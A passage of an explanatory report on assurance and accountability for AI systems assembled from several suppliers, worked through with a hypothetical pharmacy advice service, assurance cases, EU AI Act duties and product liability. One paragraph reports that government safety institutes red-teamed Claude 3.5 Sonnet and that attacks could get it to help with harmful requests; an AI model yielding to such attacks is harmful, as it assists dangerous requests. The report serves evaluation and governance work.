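For E, Bloomfield and Rushby go too far in arguing that trying to make the AI itself trustworthy usually gives little credible assurance. With a better model, fewer faulty answers get past the guard. Suppose seven in 10,000 get past it now. If B halves the number of faulty answers and the guard still catches the same share of them, only three or four will get through. E therefore has good reason to pay for B's improvement, though it should not depend on it.

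Guards can also give early warning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether lesser claims still hold. If E's code usually withholds 20 answers a week and suddenly withholds 200, some component has probably changed, even if no overdose has reached a customer.

### Evidence that a supplier will not show

E may still need facts that only a supplier has, such as whether B trained its version on real prescriptions. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) describes this problem from the buyer's side, drawing on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Suppliers were often reluctant to share information because they wanted to protect trade secrets and intellectual property. Existing model cards also tend to mix claims with evidence,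 and suppliers may use them to advertise.

Powell and Oswald propose that the supplier and the buyer write the assurance case together, using a "system card" that covers the supply chain, performance, security, law and ethics. The buyer would usually run its own performance tests, because a supplier cannot fully reproduce the conditions in which the buyer will use the system. They had not yet tried the card on real systems when they published, so the study is better evidence of what buyers lack than of whether the card works.

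One interviewee said that "contract is king". Powell and Oswald suggest contract terms that allow audits and spot checks, require suppliers to report and fix faults, and preserve a copy of the system as it was when harm occurred. An auditor could examine secret material in a protected setting without handing it to the buyer. The table compares this with other ways E could use evidence it cannot see.

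| Method | What E learns | What E still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The supplier accepts a penalty if its statement is false | The statement itself |
| Independent audit | A named expert considers the evidence adequate | The expert's competence and independence, and that the supplier showed everything relevant |
| Attested test run | A particular test program produced the result from a particular model file | That the test was a good one, and that customers receive the same model |
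| Restricted access for testers | How the model responded to the testers' questions | That the testers had enough access, and that the model has not changed |

A warranty may persuade a supplier to be careful, but a payment after an overdose does not make the supplier's claim true. Powell and Oswald accept that warranties can sometimes make up for secrecy, but add that incomplete knowledge may not be good enough in national security. It may not be good enough for medicines either.

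An attested test run uses the same signing hardware that could show which model a server has loaded. The hardware records hashes of the model and the test program, runs the test in a sealed area and signs the result. B's weights and E's questions can both stay secret, which keeps B from training on the questions. But B could run the test on 20 versions and send E only the best result. To prevent this, B should commit to the hash of the version it sells before E chooses the questions.

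Habli and colleagues describe how the British and American government AI safety institutes jointly evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since replaced by newer models, before its release. The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. The American institute found that such attacks could make the model help with potentially harmful requests. The evaluation shows that a supplier can allow independent testing without publishing the model's weights, and that the testers can report unwelcome results. The institutes did not test the model with C's passages or E's template, so their results don't show how it would behave with them.

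An auditor could answer E's question about B's training data more directly by searching the files for real prescriptions. Finding none would be evidence only about the files B handed over. E would also need evidence that B had used no others, such as a signed training record that lists the hash of every dataset.

### Narrowing the claim

Before E writes its case, it needs a top claim that it can defend. The table shows how E might get there.

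| Claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| The service is safe. | Nobody can say what would count as a failure. |
| Answers include every warning a customer needs. | A customer may forget to mention a medicine. |
| Answers include every leaflet warning about the medicines the customer selects. | E cannot check every medicine on sale. |
| The same, for 20 painkillers combined with 300 other medicines. | No language model is right every time, and an answer can play down a warning it includes. |

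Lee and colleagues call a claim "constrained" when it covers only stated operating conditions. E's final version is constrained in several ways:

*When an adult asks about taking one of 20 listed painkillers with other medicines selected from E's menu of 300, at most one answer in 1,000 omits a leaflet warning about any pair that includes the painkiller, plays one down, or gives a painkiller dose above the leaflet's maximum. The claim covers the component versions in use on 1 November.*

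E has also relaxed its limit from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, because the new claim includes failures that only people can judge. It can keep the stricter limit as a separate claim about doses, supported by more tests.

E can honestly narrow its claim only if the service stays within the limits. If E promised nothing about children but kept answering questions about them, the claim would be true, but children would be no safer. E's code should therefore send every question outside the limits to a pharmacist. If the claim covered only a tenth of the questions the service still answered, E should tell customers and regulators.

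### A short case for the pharmacy service

The argument divides failures into the kinds listed in the claim. Sub-claims 1 to 3 cover missing warnings, sub-claim 4 covers doses, and sub-claim 5 covers answers that play down a warning. Sub-claim 6 keeps the test results relevant.

| Sub-claim | Kind of support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. E's code knows which medicines the customer selected. | Component evidence | Tests of every entry in the menu |
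| 2. The code prints the leaflets' warnings about each relevant pair, word for word, below the answer. | Component evidence | An automatic test of all 6,000 pairs |
| 3. C's leaflets are current and complete. | Trust in a supplier | C's promise to deliver new editions within a week, and a pharmacist's spot checks |
| 4. E withholds answers with too high a dose. | Runtime check | Code that compares each dose with a table from another source, and withholds any dose it cannot read |
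| 5. The model's text does not play down the printed warnings. | Whole-system testing | Pharmacists read 3,000 answers and found none that did |
| 6. Customers receive the versions that E tested. | Trust in suppliers | Promises from A, B, C and D, and E's weekly comparison of answers |

The evidence in the table is hypothetical. In the whole-system test, the pharmacists also look for missing warnings and doses that are too high, because the code for sub-claim 4 could miss a phrase such as "take double your usual amount". If they find no failure of any kind in 3,000 answers to questions sampled from the traffic that the claim covers, E can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. Generating the answers costs $30 at one cent each, and reading them takes 50 hours at one minute each. If the pharmacists found one failure, E would need a fresh test of about 4,700 answers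 with no more than one failure.

The other sub-claims are still needed because that test could miss a dangerous but rare pair. With 3,000 questions about single pairs, it could cover at most half of the 6,000 possible pairs, and most of the questions would be about common pairs. Sub-claim 2 covers every pair because no language model is involved in printing the warnings.

E can make this case without any information from B about its training examples or from A about its weights. E makes up for most of that missing information with printed warnings, a dose check and pharmacists' time. Sub-claim 5 is the weakest part of the case, because it rests entirely on a sample and no simple check supports it. Sub-claims 3 and 6 are also weak, because a supplier could break its promise and E might not find out for a week.

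### Which changes reopen the case

Powell and Oswald advise buyers to revisit their system card whenever they use a supplied algorithm in a new setting or combine it with other AI systems, and to start a new card if much of the evidence no longer applies. Dividing its case into separate sub-claims lets E see how much work each change creates.

| Change | What E has to do again |
|---|---|
| A alters the base model, or B retrains its version | The whole-system test, and a check that the dose code can read the new model's wording |
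| C adds a new edition of a leaflet | The test of the affected pairs, the maximum doses for that medicine, and a sample of answers about it |
| C changes its passage length or ranking | The whole-system test |
| D changes its routing rule | The whole-system test, because each model will receive different questions |
| E redesigns the phone display | The test that every warning appears on the screen |
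| E adds insulin | The top claim and every sub-claim |

If C halved its passages again, customers would still get the kidney warning, because E's code prints it from the full leaflet. But B's version would no longer have the warning in its passages, and might write that the two medicines are fine together, directly above a printed warning that they may not be. That would fail sub-claim 5, so E has to repeat the whole-system test even though C did not change the model.

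## Who can make the claim, and who must supply the knowledge for it

E's assurance case depends partly on its suppliers' promises. If C fails to deliver the new leaflets it promised and a customer is hurt, it is unclear who should answer for the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the **problem of many hands** in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine kinds of condition under which nobody can be held accountable for an AI system, and one of its themes is supply chains that cross company boundaries.

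Responsibility for the pharmacy service can mean several things:

- A firm is **to blame** if it did something wrong that it could have avoided and should have known about.
- A firm is **liable** if the law makes it pay compensation or a penalty, which can happen without any fault on its part.
- A firm **can vouch** for the service if it has enough evidence to support an assurance claim about it.

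E might be liable for an injury it did everything reasonable to prevent. A laboratory that tested the assembled service could vouch for it without owing an injured customer anything. C might be to blame for keeping quiet about its shorter passages even if no court made it pay.

### Whose job engineers think it is

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI builders about the harms their work might cause. The sample included four university researchers, seven open-source contributors and employees of eight companies. The interviewees came from four continents, and all but one were men. Most interviews lasted about an hour.

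The participants generally accepted that AI could do harm, but thought preventing it was somebody else's job. One who worked far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used the pipe for gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demonstrations expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Further downstream, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users.

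Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity. The participants were used to ignoring the inner workings of other people's modules, and had extended this habit to other people's harms. Teams often treated ethics paperwork, such as model cards, as low-status work and passed it to contractors, partly because it could take surprisingly long.

Some participants did act when they could see how a customer would use their work. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition. On another team, an engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers on 15-hour shifts, and the team let the project lapse.

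The sample was small and recruited partly through personal contacts, and interviews record people's views rather than their behavior. The study also predates most products built on large language models. It is good evidence that engineers can sincerely hold these attitudes, but it doesn't establish how many do.

Widder and Nafus suggest three ways forward. Firms could keep the present division of work but let each one add to a model card as the model changes hands. They could also strengthen the links between firms, with contracts and customers who ask harder questions. Or they could give up modular production and build each system with the people it affects. Building this way is slow. In one of their examples, developing a patient intake form involved 19 months of weekly meetings with community health workers. The shared model card would have suited E. B could have added to it that its version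 leaves out risks its passages omit, and C could have added its passage length.

### What developers publish about finished agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 widely used AI agents as of 31 December 2025. They tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, eight of them about safety, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety fields.

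| Kind of agent | Number | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for automating business tasks | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat assistants | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Only four of the 30 agents had a system card about the agent itself. Others relied on documents about the underlying model, which was nearly always from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Staufer and colleagues warn that such documents may give buyers false assurance, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and rules. For 25 agents, they found no results from the developer's own safety tests.

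The business tools are most like E's service. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built with one of them as a joint product of the platform provider, who cannot foresee every use, and the customer, who has no way to inspect the model.

A developer with an empty field may still have done testing, since the index covers only public information, and a paying customer may learn more. Only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries. The index also leaves out agents built for a single subject, such as medicines, and some of the products it covers have changed since.

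### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some disclosure and places its main duties on the **provider** of a system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition, which includes a firm that has others develop an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. E is therefore the provider of the pharmacy service, even though it has not trained any model.

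The strictest rules apply only to high-risk systems. E's service might qualify as a medical device, since the EU's Court of Justice held in *Snitem* (2017) that software can be one if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. If E operates in the EU and its service is high-risk, the 2024 text has rules for several parties.

**Firms that change a system.** Under Article 25, another firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists the same triggers. If another pharmacy chain rebranded E's service, it would become the provider, and E would have to give it the necessary information and technical help.

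**Suppliers of components.** The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the "necessary" information, technical access and other help that the suppliers will give the provider. This requirement covers C's tool and D's router. It exempts free open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. The parties decide what is necessary, so the agreement would include C's passage length only if one of them thought to ask for it or offer it.

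**Makers of general-purpose models.** Article 53 requires A to maintain up-to-date documentation that helps firms building on its model understand what the model can and cannot do. The documentation must cover at least acceptable uses, the maximum input size, and the type and origin of the training data, but it need not include test results for medicines. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that such information is generic, because a developer probably cannot predict the risks of each use.

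B has fewer duties than A. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider of the modified model only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. B's adapter would use a tiny fraction of that, so E would have to get information about B's training examples through its written agreement with B.

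A's duty already applies, but the rules for high-risk systems do not. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives delays in technical standards as one reason for postponing the rules. By October, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management.

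The amendments also let the Commission limit some duties, including those in Article 25, where the law on specific products already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. If E's service is a medical device, E does not yet know exactly what it will be able to demand from C under the Act.

### Whether a new component requires a new assessment

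Before launch, the provider of a high-risk system must show in a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 of the 2024 text requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition does not mention replacing a component.

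C's shorter passages meet the first half of the definition because E had not planned for them. They meet the second half only if the missing warnings put the service in breach of the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy. The rule sets out what E must do about a harmful change but does not help E discover one. E would have to test the whole service to find out whether there was a breach, and it had no reason to do so because C had not announced the change.

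E could address this in its first assessment by stating that C may vary the length of its passages between 100 and 300 words, and that E will repeat the whole-system test after each change. A change within those limits would then be planned and would not require a new assessment. E therefore benefits from writing down its assumptions. But E could also write a plan so broad that it covered almost any change, and the assessor would have to refuse it.

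Article 25 applies to "any" third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system. Read literally, it might make C the provider of the pharmacy service because C changed a setting in its own search tool. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this.

### When a component maker has to pay

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured customer must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but need not show that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that a defect is excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one that the customer has shown to be likely. The customer does not have to work out whether C's passages or B's training caused the missing warning.

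Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. Under the directive, courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with that product.

The maker of a component is liable too, but only if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. The component maker can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the product into which someone else integrated the component. If the makers of the component and the product are both liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other.

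This works well for an ordinary faulty part. If C's software had returned passages about the wrong medicine, the customer could sue C or E. The missing warning is different, because C's software did what C had promised and B's version used the passages faithfully. E would probably have to pay, and could recover little from B or C. The integrator is therefore most likely to pay alone for the failures that are hardest to trace to one supplier.

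The directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, and a defence based on that exclusion could leave the customer with nothing under the directive. C could argue that a leaflet with a wrong dose is only information, and E might try to argue the same about a chatbot's answer. Courts will have to decide how far the exclusion extends.

### One responsible firm or several

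The argument for making the integrator responsible for everything is that only the integrator chooses the combination. E decided to use B's version with C's tool, and E is the only firm that can test them together. Customers would also know whom to sue, and E would have a strong reason to choose its suppliers carefully.

It would also stop companies from blaming their software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. Reed and colleagues describe a Dutch tax authority system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority defended the system by arguing that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the country's data protection authority rejected this argument.

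Reed and colleagues object to regulating only the firm that uses the AI. That firm may not know about a risk because a supplier has kept it confidential, because the supplier is unaware of it, or because the risk arises only when the parts interact. The researchers would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but also give duties to the other firms involved, according to each firm's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would place new duties on companies like Microsoft.

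They describe two ways to do this. A regulator can require firms to obtain certain promises from their suppliers. Britain's financial regulator does so for outsourced services, and suppliers responded by offering terms designed for financial firms. The law can also regulate suppliers directly, as Britain can now do with companies whose failure might threaten its financial system. Direct regulation reaches suppliers that are too powerful for firms to negotiate with, but a supplier that sells worldwide could face many overlapping and contradictory rules.

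Courts may also hold suppliers responsible without new regulation. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Blycha and colleagues also cite, the plaintiff claimed that Workday, a supplier of hiring software, had acted as the employers' agent. An American court let the claim proceed in 2024, without finding that Workday had done anything wrong.

### Both views applied to the missing warning

No firm could have predicted the missing ibuprofen warning from what it knew when C shortened its passages.

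| Firm | What it contributed | What it knew | What it could have done beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ran B's version on its servers | Nothing about the passages | Very little |
| B | Trained its version to answer strictly from passages | That its version did this | Told E, or changed the training |
| C | Halved its passages | That it had made the change | Announced it |
| D | Sent questions about two drugs to B's version | Its routing rule | Told E the rule |
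| E | Combined the parts | None of these settings | Asked for them, and tested the service more often |

If E alone is responsible, an injured customer has a clear claim, and E has a reason to look for such faults. But E would not know when anything had changed. The whole-system test takes pharmacists 50 hours, so running it every week would take 2,600 hours a year. If the suppliers announced their changes and made ten a year, E would need only 500 hours, and it could test before a change reached customers. C could announce a change with one email, but it has little reason to do so if E pays for every accident.

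Dividing responsibility after the accident raises a different problem, because Reed and colleagues' four criteria point to different firms and include no rule for weighing one against another. C contributed the change that set off the fault but did not know how B's version used C's passages. B knew how its version used them but not that they had changed. E controlled the combination but knew least about its parts. If a court applied the criteria, the customer might wait years for compensation while the firms argued.

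Treating a firm's knowledge as grounds for blame could also reward ignorance. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors in detail creates evidence a regulator can use against it, while a firm that monitors very little can plausibly say it did not know. B would be safer from a regulator if it never tested what its version does with incomplete passages.

The criteria work better for assigning duties in advance. A would have to give notice before it alters the base model, B to disclose what its version leaves out, C to announce changes to its passages, and D to disclose its routing rule. E would have to test the service after each notice and compensate any customer the service failed. After an accident, E and C would argue about whether C had sent the notice, which is much easier to settle than how far C was to blame for an interaction nobody had foreseen.

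This arrangement fits both views, since Reed and colleagues also keep the regulated firm primarily responsible. The remaining dispute is whether the suppliers' duties should come from contracts or from the law. If E is an important customer of C, a contract may be enough. But A is unlikely to change its terms for one pharmacy chain, so E needs the law or a regulator's help with A. In either case, the duty should cover changes as well as descriptions, because an accurate document about C's old passages would not have helped E.

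Different firms would also provide different remedies. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. E could stop the bad answers by sending the questions to a pharmacist, and could compensate the customer. C or B would have to correct its own component. E needed information from both B and C to prevent the fault.

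Even if every supplier met its duties, E would receive C's notice about shorter passages and B's note about strict answers separately. Someone would still have to see why they mattered together, or run the test that would show it. C and B can't do this because they can't run the assembled service, so E has to make the claim about the whole service unless it gives an outside tester access.

E also earns money from the service, which gives it a reason not to search thoroughly for problems. According to *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for AI in safety-critical systems, Thompson proposed adding bodies with a duty of oversight and giving conflicting responsibilities to different organisations. For the pharmacy service, an independent auditor could receive the suppliers' notices at the same time as E and check that E had run the test.
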